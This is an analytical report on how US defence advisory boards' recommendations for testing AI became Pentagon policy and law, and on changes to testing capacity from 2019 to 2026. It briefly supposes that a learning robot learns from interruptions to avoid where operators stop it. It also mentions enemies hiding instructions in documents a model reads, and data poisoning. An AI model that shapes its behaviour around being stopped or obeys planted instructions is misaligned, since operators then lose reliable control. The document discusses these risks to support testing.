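The Defense Science Board suggested that research might start with how the military decides when to trust people, who are also learning systems. A pilot passes exams, flies with an instructor and gradually gets more freedom, and the Board proposed qualifying machines in a similar way. However, examiners rely on what people have in common. A pilot who lands safely in rain and in crosswinds will probably manage both together, but a neural network that handles each condition well may fail on the combination. Passing a human-style exam is therefore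 weaker evidence for trusting a machine than for trusting a person.

### Which diagnoses apply to models that do not learn in use?

A few of the problems arise only when a system keeps learning in the field. Its test results go out of date even if no engineer changes it and its environment stays the same. Copies of the system also become different from one another, which undermines the old test system because it relied on copies being alike. The Defense Science Board expected operators to spend time shaping their own "ever-evolving instantiation" of the software to suit their missions and style. If a hundred vehicles each learn from their own patrols, the Army soon has a hundred different systems. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for each one would take about 300,000 trials in total without a failure, instead of 2,995.

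Stopping a system that is still learning can also affect what it learns. If a patrol robot earns a higher score for each completed route, and operators often halt it near a market, it may learn to avoid the market, although the operators only wanted it to wait. The Defense Innovation Board called safe interruption of continually learning systems "no easy task", but cited research in which some learning agents came to behave optimally despite interruptions. Testers have to check that the stop command works on any robot, but if the robot is still learning, they also have to check what it learns from being stopped.

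Even if the Pentagon banned models from learning while in use, it would still have most of the problems in the table. Testers of frozen models still need data, tools, skills and agreed metrics, and they need to run new tests after each retraining.

Most generative models now in wide use are frozen. Developers train a language model, release a fixed version and later replace it. Its word choice is often partly random, but testers can handle that by repeating trials.

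However, a frozen model can be part of a system that changes. Many assistants store notes from earlier conversations or look up documents before answering. If an assistant saves a mistaken note on Monday, it may give a worse answer on Friday with the same parameters. Its behaviour then depends on what it has encountered and in what order, which the Defense Science Board had described as a problem of learning systems. Testers can at least clear the notes and start again from a known state, but they also have to test with realistic notes, since the assistant will have accumulated notes when people use it.

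Of the ten diagnoses, missing metrics probably matter most for these models, because open-ended writing has no single correct answer. Human-machine teams matter almost as much, because a tired analyst can easily accept a fluent mistake. Adversarial testing also takes a new form, because an enemy can hide instructions in documents that the model reads. All three problems would remain even if testers solved every problem of learning in use.

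## Which recommendations were written into policy or law?

The Defense Innovation Board's five ethical principles for AI became policy faster than any of the other recommendations. The Board approved them on 31 October 2019, and the Secretary of Defense adopted them 113 days later, in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, describes them as based on the Board's recommendations.

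The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles were easier to adopt because adopting them cost nothing and a statute had already created a need for them. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 made one senior official responsible for coordinating the Pentagon's work on AI and required that official to help develop ethical and legal policies for it. The job went to the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who therefore needed something like the principles before the Board had finished writing them. The Board presented its principles as support for this mandate.

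### What the rewording permits

GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* calls the adopted list "just about identical" to the proposed one. That is fair for the list as a whole, but the principle about testing changed more than this suggests. The proposed wording here comes from the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019):

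| Part of the "reliable" principle | Proposed, October 2019 | Adopted, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "should" | "will" |
| Limits of the system | "domain of use" | "uses" |
| What testers examine | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security and effectiveness" |
| What happens | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" |

"Will" is firmer than "should", and "effectiveness" has an established meaning for operational testers, who by law determine whether a weapon is effective in combat. But a system can be effective in the conditions its users expect and fail badly in others. "Robustness" covered those other conditions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions".

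The change from "domain of use" to "uses" matters for a similar reason. "Finding military vehicles in drone video" is a well-defined use, but a domain of use would also specify the terrain, weather and cameras for which the test results hold. The earlier recogniser scored 91.5 percent on a mostly desert test set but only 60 percent over snow. It would pass if officials required 90 percent for the use, but if they had to name snow as part of the domain, somebody would probably ask for the snow score. Officials can still include such conditions in a "well-defined use", but the new wording doesn't require them to.

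The adopted "governable" principle is also weaker than the Board's, which called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that misbehave. The adopted text asks only for the ability to disengage or deactivate them. A drone that its operator could switch off from a console would satisfy that, even if it could not stop itself after losing contact. The Board had relied partly on automatic stops to make up for tests that it thought might be impossible.

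Later rules restored much of the missing content. *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Since December 2024, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has required operational testers to use some data unlike anything in the training set. Both documents also repeat or cite the 2020 principles, a general statement of values that programmes now have to address in reviews and test plans. Neither document sets a minimum score for reliability.

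### Testing after fielding

The duty to keep testing a system after it enters service has a longer history than the studies suggest:

- *November 2012.* The original directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic developmental and operational testing. Programmes also had to retest the system if they changed it after the initial operational test.
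- *February 2020.* The "reliable" principle extended testing to all the Pentagon's AI, "across their entire life cycles".
- *January 2023.* Under the revised directive, after initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E".
- *December 2024.* Under the new manual, operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems "must extend into operations and sustainment".

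The Defense Science Board's 2016 call for lifecycle testing cannot have caused a duty that dates from 2012. The Board also published a study in 2012, the same year as the directive, but that study mainly recommended research on test techniques. The 2023 and 2024 rules resemble the Board's 2016 advice, but they also resemble later advice from the Commission and the National Academies, as well as ordinary commercial practice. The resemblance therefore does not show which of these sources influenced the officials who wrote the rules.

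Under the 2023 directive, if a programme changes the software of an armed drone, for example, testers first check that critical safety features have not got worse, using automated tools where feasible. They also look for new "operating states", such as a mode in which the drone searches for targets without a route. Each new state gets its own tests, and a change in how the drone moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

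This suits software with written rules better than a learned model. Retraining the drone's recogniser might make it much more likely to mistake a lorry for a missile launcher without changing the drone's operating states, which would still be search, track and fire. Under the directive, testers must also look for "other relevant changes", so they are still responsible for finding the error, but following the detailed procedure will not reveal it.

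The directive also does not say how much testing is "appropriate". Suppose the old version fires on the wrong target in 1 of every 1,000 simulated engagements, and the new one does so in 2. By the formula used earlier for the warning system, testers need about 23,500 engagements with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A programme that ran only 500 might truthfully report that it had found no deterioration.

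CNAS (2023) compared the two versions of the directive line by line and found that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, but now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. CNAS called this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure that a complicated weapon never fails, but it lets officials decide what is sufficient after they have read the results. Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new directive revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it, which seems right with regard to testing.

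The directive applies only to weapons, not to unarmed drones or autonomous cyber systems, even if they use the same recogniser as a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A weapon that officials class as semi-autonomous needs no senior review, but the directive's testing requirements still apply to it.

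### The manual for operational testers

The 2024 manual has a wider scope. It belongs to a set that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued under a new instruction, 5000.98. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page from the Director's office, lists five manuals in the set, on survivability, test plans, simulation, AI and software. The AI manual covers unarmed as well as armed systems, and several of its requirements answer complaints from the advisers and research centres:

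- Programme managers must make sure that operational testers have access to training data and the model's technical specifications. Porter and colleagues, and later Seif and colleagues, had described testers who could not get them.
- The test team must include experts in AI or autonomy.
- Programme managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs further operational testing.
- Tests of survivability must include attacks on the AI, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive the model.
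- Testers must use automation to the maximum extent possible.

The most useful part is probably the division of data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so both sides can check the model in the same way. The fourth is secret, represents real operating conditions, and includes unfamiliar cases. If a recogniser gets 95 percent right on the shared set but 80 percent on the secret one, testers know something is wrong, but they still have to find out whether the developers tuned the model too closely to familiar images or the new conditions are just harder.

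The citation of the 2020 principles is a documented link to the Defense Innovation Board's advisory work. There is also a probable link to Freeman and colleagues, whose 2023 sponsors included the Director's deputy for policy and emerging technologies. The manual suggests judging test data partly by whether a dataset contains the same combinations of features as the operational environment, which is very close to the combinatorial coverage that Freeman and colleagues had worked on. But other researchers had worked on combinatorial testing before them, and sponsoring a study does not prove that anyone used it.

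The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. This is a reasonable place to start because the methods are better understood. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The Department of Defense plans to update it when test procedures for these "mature". As a result, in 2024 the department still had no binding operational test procedures for much of the software that had worried the Defense Science Board eight years earlier.

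The manual partly covers systems that keep learning in use. It requires testers to record whether a model is trained during test events and to describe how a system's behaviour changes as it learns from its inputs. It does not explain how to predict a system's later behaviour from its test results. The Board had asked the Director in 2016 for a new way to test such software, so that recommendation was at best half adopted.

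### Developmental testing got guidebooks

The Defense Innovation Board addressed its main recommendation on test procedures to the developmental testing office. That office later issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), possibly in response. In September, the Department of Defense (2025) published a second guidebook, which covers autonomous systems.

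According to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, instructions and manuals set out what testing programmes must do, while guidebooks give practitioners detailed advice on how to do it. A programme manager who ignores a guidebook breaks no rule unless a binding document imposes the same duty. The guidebook on autonomous systems is, however, based on binding policies, including the 2023 directive and the general instruction on testing, 5000.89.

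The stronger rules on AI came from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, although none of the Innovation Board's twelve recommendations was addressed to the Director. This is awkward for programmes because developmental testing comes before operational testing, and faults are cheapest to fix at that earlier stage.

This could still change. The CSIAC slides show a future instruction on developmental testing, and Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported a binding manual on cyber testing in March 2026. The Department of Defense has also turned guidance into rules before, when its *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), on test plans and strategies, replaced a 2017 guidebook and a 2019 memorandum on a pilot programme.

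### What Congress did

Congress wrote little of this into law itself. The authorisation acts mostly tell an official to produce something:

- *Fiscal year 2021.* The act told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which the institute published in January 2023. This resembles the Commission's advice to have the institute supply metrics and tools, but the act became law two months before the Commission's final report, and the framework does not bind the Pentagon.
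- *Fiscal year 2022.* The act contained the request for the Defense Science Board's 2024 study. The AI manual also draws part of its authority from section 223, on digital technology for testing how weapons survive attack.
- *Fiscal year 2026.* The act told the Secretary to set up a team to assess AI models, and gave it until June 2027 to write a framework for the whole department.
- *Fiscal year 2027.* The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, section 917 would give the command operational test authority, but only the Senate version contains it.

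The 2026 provision comes closest to the testing framework that the Commission proposed in July 2020. The Commission wanted the framework ready six months after someone was assigned to develop it, but under the act it would be ready almost seven years after the proposal.

Section 917 could affect the independence of operational testing. Soldiers who use robots every day would design realistic trials, and they could talk to developers directly, as the Defense Science Board wanted in 2016. But testers may find it hard to recommend a delay if they report to the commander who wants the robots. The services have faced this problem for decades and responded by separating their test organisations from the developers, and a new command could do the same.

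### New orders in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 worked against some of these rules. It listed test and evaluation among the obstacles to rapid fielding and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can therefore waive any of the directives and manuals described above, at least where they go further than the law.

In June the President issued NSPM-11, which Crowell & Moring (2026) thought could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum gave the Secretary 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and required annual reviews after that. Counting from 5 June, the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so a newer version may already have replaced the 2023 directive.

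Much else in the memorandum resembles what the Commission recommended. Agencies must use "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to check AI systems. A plan for computing resources should include an AI test range, if funding allows. Within 120 days, by 3 October, the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard test methods for review. The Secretary was to work through the National Security Agency, which is a strange choice if the aim was to build on the 2024 manual, since the Pentagon's own test offices had written most of the existing rules.

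The timetable is more worrying because the new test methods and a faster buying process had the same 120-day deadline, and the memorandum does not require the methods to be ready before the faster buying begins. The new buying process is meant to let agencies bring in the most advanced commercial models rapidly. These are mostly generative models, which the 2024 manual excludes.

A new instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that it requires programmes to plan testing early and connect operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that build and release software. The instruction also calls for use of the special software acquisition path, which no weapon programme was using when the Defense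 Science Board looked in 2024. This is close to what the Board and MITRE had wanted. It may help with ordinary software because it removes some of the obstacles to using known testing methods, but it does not provide methods that have yet to be developed.

The instruction requires contracts to include enough intellectual property and data rights to operate, maintain, modify and protect software. ExecutiveGov's summary does not list testing among those purposes, so testers who want a contractor's training data would still have to rely mainly on the 2024 manual.

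At the end of September, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on a future command for autonomous warfare, in an effort called Project Agincourt. National Law Review reports that the office in charge will try a purchasing approach that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Existing testing rules presumably apply unless somebody waives them.

### How far the main recommendations got

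The table grades the recommendations only on whether a rule exists.

| Recommendation | Closest rule | Force | Link to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, including reliability (Innovation Board, 2019) | Memorandum of February 2020, repeated in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binding but general | Documented |
| Testing throughout a system's life (Science Board, 2016; National Academies, 2023) | The same directive and Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | Binding for weapons and for operational testing | Resemblance |
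| New tests for software that learns (Science Board, 2016) | Manual 5000.101 | Binding, mainly for supervised learning | Resemblance |
| Test procedures for AI in development (Innovation Board, 2019) | Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 | Advisory | Resemblance |
| A common framework for testing AI (Commission, 2020) | Act for fiscal year 2026; NSPM-11 | Orders to write one | Resemblance |
| One simulation strategy for a system's whole life (Science Board, 2016) | Manual 5000.102, on checking models | Binding on checks, but not a single strategy | Resemblance |
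| Testing built into frequent software releases (Science Board, 2024) | Software instruction of September 2026 | Binding | Resemblance |

Officials rarely cite the reports that persuaded them, so a study can change minds without leaving a record. But the same ideas were also circulating at software companies, universities and the test offices themselves, so a later rule that resembles a board's advice did not necessarily come from it.

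The software instruction is new, so it is presumably still in force. The operational testing manuals also appear to be in force, since the Director's office still listed them on its website in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because a web page can stay up after the rules it describes have lapsed. The directive on autonomous weapons is the least certain of the three to still be in force. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to align all their relevant policies with it and review them every year, so the manuals may change too.

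### Advice to offices that disappeared

Some recommendations failed to become rules partly because the post they were addressed to was abolished. In 2012 and 2016, the Defense Science Board sent much of its advice to the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. In December 2016, six months after the second study came out, Congress ordered the Pentagon to abolish that post. On 1 February 2018, its duties passed to two new under secretaries, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment.

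The Board wanted one official to require a single simulation strategy from early design to operations. When that official's post was abolished, its work passed to two under secretaries, which made the proposal harder to carry out. The under secretary for research and engineering took over developmental testing, while the other managed purchasing and maintenance. They would have had to agree on a strategy, and no one had asked either of them for one.

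The directive on autonomous weapons remained in force through the same reorganisation. It had assigned duties to the old under secretary in 2012, and the 2023 revision divided them between that official's successors. Similarly, duties that might once have gone to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center went to the Chief Digital and AI Office. When an office closes, someone has to reassign its written duties, but a recommendation made to it can lapse.

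The people who wrote the recommendations were often no longer in a position to ask officials what they had done about them. When Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin dismissed advisory board members in February 2021, the Defense Innovation Board's promised papers on testing AI were overdue. The Commission closed later that year. The Defense Science Board resumed work and finished its 2024 study, but the Pentagon merged it with the Innovation Board 17 months later. These changes did not cancel any of the advice, which had no legal force.

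### Draft laws and memoranda

The Commission tried to avoid this problem by attaching draft legislation to its final report, so that members of Congress could add a proposal to the annual authorisation act without writing it themselves. The Defense Science Board and Defense Innovation Board sent most of their advice to the Secretary and under secretaries, who could adopt it with a signature.

The memorandum was clearly the faster route. The Secretary adopted the ethical principles in less than four months, and no draft law could have moved much faster. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because Pentagon leaders had asked for the principles, the 2019 act already required an official to work on the subject, and nobody had to build or pay for anything. The Commission's July 2020 framework was also a memo, sent to Congress and the executive branch, but its only similar advantage was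 that Congress had asked for general advice.

Laws are harder to undo than policies. NSPM-11 cancelled the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI in a single sentence, and a Pentagon board can waive a manual. But neither a presidential memorandum nor the board can remove the statutory rule that an assessment based entirely on computer models does not count as operational testing. If a future Secretary wanted to field an AI weapon after testing it only in simulation, that old rule would probably be a bigger obstacle than anything written about AI since 2012.

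The provisions on AI testing usually order the Pentagon to write a framework but let it decide what goes in, which limits how much they help. A law that fixed the details, such as a minimum number of trials, might suit a system that recognises vehicles but make no sense for a language model two years later. For most of the advisers' proposals, Congress would do better to specify who must test, who must have access to the data, and who may grant a waiver, and to leave the methods to manuals that testers can revise.

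## Did the Pentagon's capacity to test AI grow?

Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon's AI offices built up a test team and a set of shared test software, so some of the advice reached the second level of adoption, which is money and staff. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut the civilian posts in the department's main independent test office by about three-quarters. There is too little evidence about the third level, practice in programmes, to show a trend.

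| Capacity | Starting point | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the operational test office | 126 authorised civilian posts, May 2025 | 45 posts, January 2026 |
| AI office's test team | A team at the Joint AI Center, 2021 | A unit under a deputy chief, February 2025; size unclear |
| Money for AI testing | Contract ceiling above $249 million, February 2021 | Unclear |
| Shared test software | A plan, August 2022 | Still on the AI office's website, July 2026 |
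| Ranges and simulators | About $6.5 billion of unfunded construction, 2024 | Test director still reporting gaps, March 2026 |
| Practice in programmes | Project Maven's checks on vendors' models, 2019–20 | Flight tests of uncrewed combat aircraft, 2025–26 |

Most of these rows show whether capacity grew or shrank, but not how fast. For example, a contract ceiling doesn't show how much was spent, and an organisation chart doesn't show how many people work in each unit.

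### The AI office's test team and tools

In February 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center invited companies to bid for AI testing work. According to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the contract had a ceiling of more than $249 million and was meant to support the whole federal government as well as the Pentagon.

Jane Pinelis ran the Center's testing. At a webinar covered by the government technology news site MeriTalk, she wanted users to know where a system had and hadn't been tested, and what it did well and badly, rather than place "blind trust" in it. Her team's test plans also included users with different levels of experience.

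The Pentagon merged the Center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which was fully running by June 2022. Pinelis became chief of its AI Assurance Directorate, according to GovCIO's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals for Warfighter Support*. The test team therefore continued after the merger.

The team's main product was the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible programs for testing AI models. CDAO's August slide presentation, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), sets out the plan for JATIC. The slides also introduce new work on testing after fielding, which then consisted mostly of questions, such as what instruments a fielded system needs and when people should intervene.

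By February 2024 the team was writing guidance, building tools and assessing programmes. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes the aim as helping testers without AI expertise reach an "~80-90% solution". That May, CDAO (2024) published four frameworks covering the model alone, its integration into a larger system, its use by people and its performance in operations.

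This was real progress on the shortage of test tools that MITRE had identified in 2019. The remaining 10 to 20 percent could still include the most important failures, because ready-made tools are best at finding familiar problems. JATIC also tests models rather than the larger systems that contain them. *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program* (Elliot and Mehmood, 2024) offered lessons from testing "critical AI systems", including how to integrate AI with older equipment. The office had therefore tested some real systems, although the abstract does not name them or give results.

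The office also had trouble finding testers. Jon Elliott, its chief of testing after the merger, told DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, that test experts were always in high demand at the Pentagon and were critical for AI assurance.

### What happened to the AI office after 2024?

In its February 2025 organisation chart, CDAO (2025) puts assurance under a deputy chief for acquisition and assurance. The acting deputy chief left in 2025, and DefenseScoop reported that the office had not publicly named replacements for her and several other senior people.

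The office then abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. An official said the closure would have "minimal mission impact" because every directorate had its own technical staff. Assurance is in a different branch on the February chart, so the closure is not good evidence that the test team lost money.

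On 14 August 2025 the Deputy Secretary moved the whole office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO, 2025). It had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let it move "much more quickly". The move could also help testing, because the same under secretary oversees developmental testing and could get the two groups to share tools. But the under secretary is now responsible both for getting AI into service quickly and for overseeing the testers who might find reasons to delay it.

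A July 2026 copy of the office's testing guidance still linked to JATIC on CDAO's website, so the tools had probably survived the upheaval, although a link doesn't show how many programmes use them. That autumn the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes will continue.

Meanwhile, AI use grew quickly. Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that its generative AI platform had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) gave no figures for staff, tools or budgets for testing.

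Testing each of 60,000 agents for one hour would take about 33 people a full year, at 1,800 working hours each. Most of the agents probably don't need individual testing, because they do low-risk office work. But one of Stanley's examples was an agent that gives real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, and an hour would be far too little to test it. The office needs a reliable way to tell these two kinds of agent apart, much as the Defense Innovation Board had recommended in 2019.

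### Ranges, simulators and trained testers

The Test Resource Management Center had begun funding prototype tools for testing AI by 2019, according to MITRE. The programme had its own technical leadership. ExecutiveGov lists Elliott as the center's former chief engineer for autonomy and AI test technology, a job he held before he worked at MITRE and the AI office. No budget for the programme has been found, so it is unclear whether it grew.

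The Pentagon still needed more capacity to test AI. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, including equipment that imitates enemy systems using AI. Its chapter on test resources lists unmanned systems among the areas where the department has to fix gaps in its ability to test. Test officials have an interest in larger test budgets, but they also know which trials the ranges could not run.

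A new simulator, Ender's Foundry, may help. The AI office is developing it with data from live exercises, and Stanley described it as a place to improve teamwork between people and machines and to invent tactics. Testers could also use it if somebody checks it against live trials, since a simulator good enough to suggest a tactic may still be too inaccurate to show that a weapon is reliable.

By March 2025 the Air Force Test Pilot School had also run its first course on testing AI, in partnership with Stanford University, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Pentagon has a standard job description for AI testers, DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, which requires knowledge of machine learning and skill in judging how well a model will perform on new cases. Managers can use it to write job adverts and find gaps in their teams, but they still have to recruit the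 testers.

### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large staff cuts in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, including no more than one senior executive. It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

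The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of them were filled. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Reducing the civilians to 30 was therefore a cut of 76, 72 or 63 percent. The office has since regained some posts.

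GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, breaks down most of the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
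| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for May add up to only 89 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to parts of the office that no longer exist. For example, the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

That closure probably matters more for AI than the total does. The directorate's head, Sandra Hobson, her executive officer, and the office's chief learning and AI officer all sponsored the 2023 research by Freeman and colleagues on testing AI and autonomy. Cyber and space had regained most of their posts by January 2026, but the table has no separate row for AI. Some of the remaining staff may understand AI, but the office no longer has the group that was set up to develop new test methods.

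### The case for the cut

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year.

The argument about redundancy has some force, because the services' own test organisations carry out the trials. The Director's office approves their plans, observes the trials and writes its own assessment, so a smaller office doesn't necessarily mean fewer trials. Some former officials interviewed in *Test subject*, an article about the reorganisation, saw promise in the change because so many layers of testing already existed.

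The office's own record can also support this view. In fiscal year 2024 it approved 24 test strategies and master plans and disapproved one, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. Reviewers who accept nearly everything may not be adding much, but the count would look the same if programmes wrote better plans because they expected a review.

Hegseth's second argument was about speed. In November 2025 he said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", as Military Times reported. Delays can also get troops killed, because they have to fight with worse weapons while they wait for better ones.

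Suppose an old jammer stops 50 percent of enemy drones. A new design stops 70 percent if it works, but one design in five has a hidden fault and stops only 30 percent. A review that would find the fault takes six months.

- If the Army fields every new design at once, its jammers stop 62 percent of drones on average (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30).
- If it waits, they stop 50 percent for six months and then 66 percent, because troops keep the old jammer wherever the new design is faulty (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50).

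Fielding the jammer at once is better for the first two years, but waiting is better after that. The argument for speed is therefore strongest in a war or when troops would soon notice the fault themselves, and weakest when a fault could stay hidden for years, such as in a missile defence system that nobody uses until a major attack. The Army could also field the jammer at once and test it at the same time, if it had enough testers.

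There were some signs that the smaller office could cope. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. Robert Behler, the Director from 2017 to 2021, had warned that 30 people could not do everything the law requires, "especially the annual report", according to CBS News. But the office published its next annual report in March 2026, with chapters on dozens of programmes.

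### The case against it, and the effects so far

Critics reply that the Director's review is not redundant, because the services' own testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon. The Director is outside the services. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees. The letter cites the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York air defence gun as reasons for creating the Director's office in 1983.

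Another question in the letter is whether the department had considered that the services were reducing their own test capabilities. This matters to Hegseth's case because the services can replace the Director's staff only if they keep enough testers. According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the department's civilian workforce had shrunk by 10 percent, more than the department's goal of 5 to 8 percent. It is unclear how many of those who left were testers.

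The department had not justified the cut in any detail. Congress told the test office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its work, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. The letter asked for the internal study behind the cut and the calculation behind the $300 million.

GAO's audit is the best evidence on the effects of the cut. The Director oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, and 173 in 2025. The cut doesn't explain the whole fall, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing or when the department cancelled or merged them. The workload still rose, from about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut to 5.8 when posts were fewest, before falling to 3.8 by January 2026.

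The office's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They also reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare. That shortage is especially bad for AI testing, because in 2024 the Defense Science Board gave electronic warfare as its example of the systems that are hardest to test.

The Institute for Defense Analyses managed the office's test data, and when its contract stopped, staff had trouble getting at the data for about two months. The end of contractor support also left them with fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes.

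Some new programmes may also be going without oversight. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to examine more of the programmes on a fast buying route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests that the law would otherwise require.

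GAO relied partly on interviews with people who had just lost many of their colleagues and had reason to emphasise the harm. But the staffing figures support what they said about workload, and the office's director was analysing the problem. GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would previously have caught. A year is a short time for such a fault to appear, and a smaller office is also less likely to find one.

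### What outside checks examined

The public checks cover organisations, policies and contracts better than they cover AI. In order, with the newest first:

- *GAO, June 2026.* The auditors examined one office, its staffing and its oversight of 173 programmes. They did not retest any weapon or grade any programme's results.
- *House hearing, May 2026.* Stanley's statement covers the Maven targeting system, the department's data platform and seven new fast-moving projects. It gives figures for users and speed but none for accuracy.
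- *Director's annual report, March 2026.* DOT&E reported on dozens of programmes across the services. It also promised to use data from contractors' tests and early operations, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the barriers between stages of testing.
- *GAO, December 2025.* This audit was about policies rather than particular programmes. The rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.
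- *Pentagon Inspector General, on Project Maven.* According to MeriTalk, the Inspector General examined how officials monitored four contracts and one cooperative agreement. The officials had followed the contract rules, but this doesn't show whether Maven's models were accurate.

The December 2025 audit is the most awkward for the department's defenders. Hegseth wanted faster testing, and GAO had recommended changes that would help speed it up. The department could adopt those changes and still cut its oversight staff, but this would be harder because early involvement takes more of a tester's time. Testers have to follow a programme for years instead of arriving at the end.

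### One programme's public record

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. They are a good test of whether the advice reached actual programmes, because the programme is new, important and unusually well publicised. The main public steps are:

1. *First flight.* A prototype called the YFQ-42A flew in California on 27 August 2025, less than two years after the programme began. ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025) reports that the flight provided data on airworthiness, autonomy and the integration of its systems. This was developmental testing.
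2. *Interchangeable software.* By February 2026 the Air Force was testing the aircraft with autonomy software built to a government-owned standard, so that different companies could supply the software and the airframe, according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026).
3. *A missile shot.* A second type, the YFQ-44A, fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target, with human oversight of the weapon's release, as described in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.
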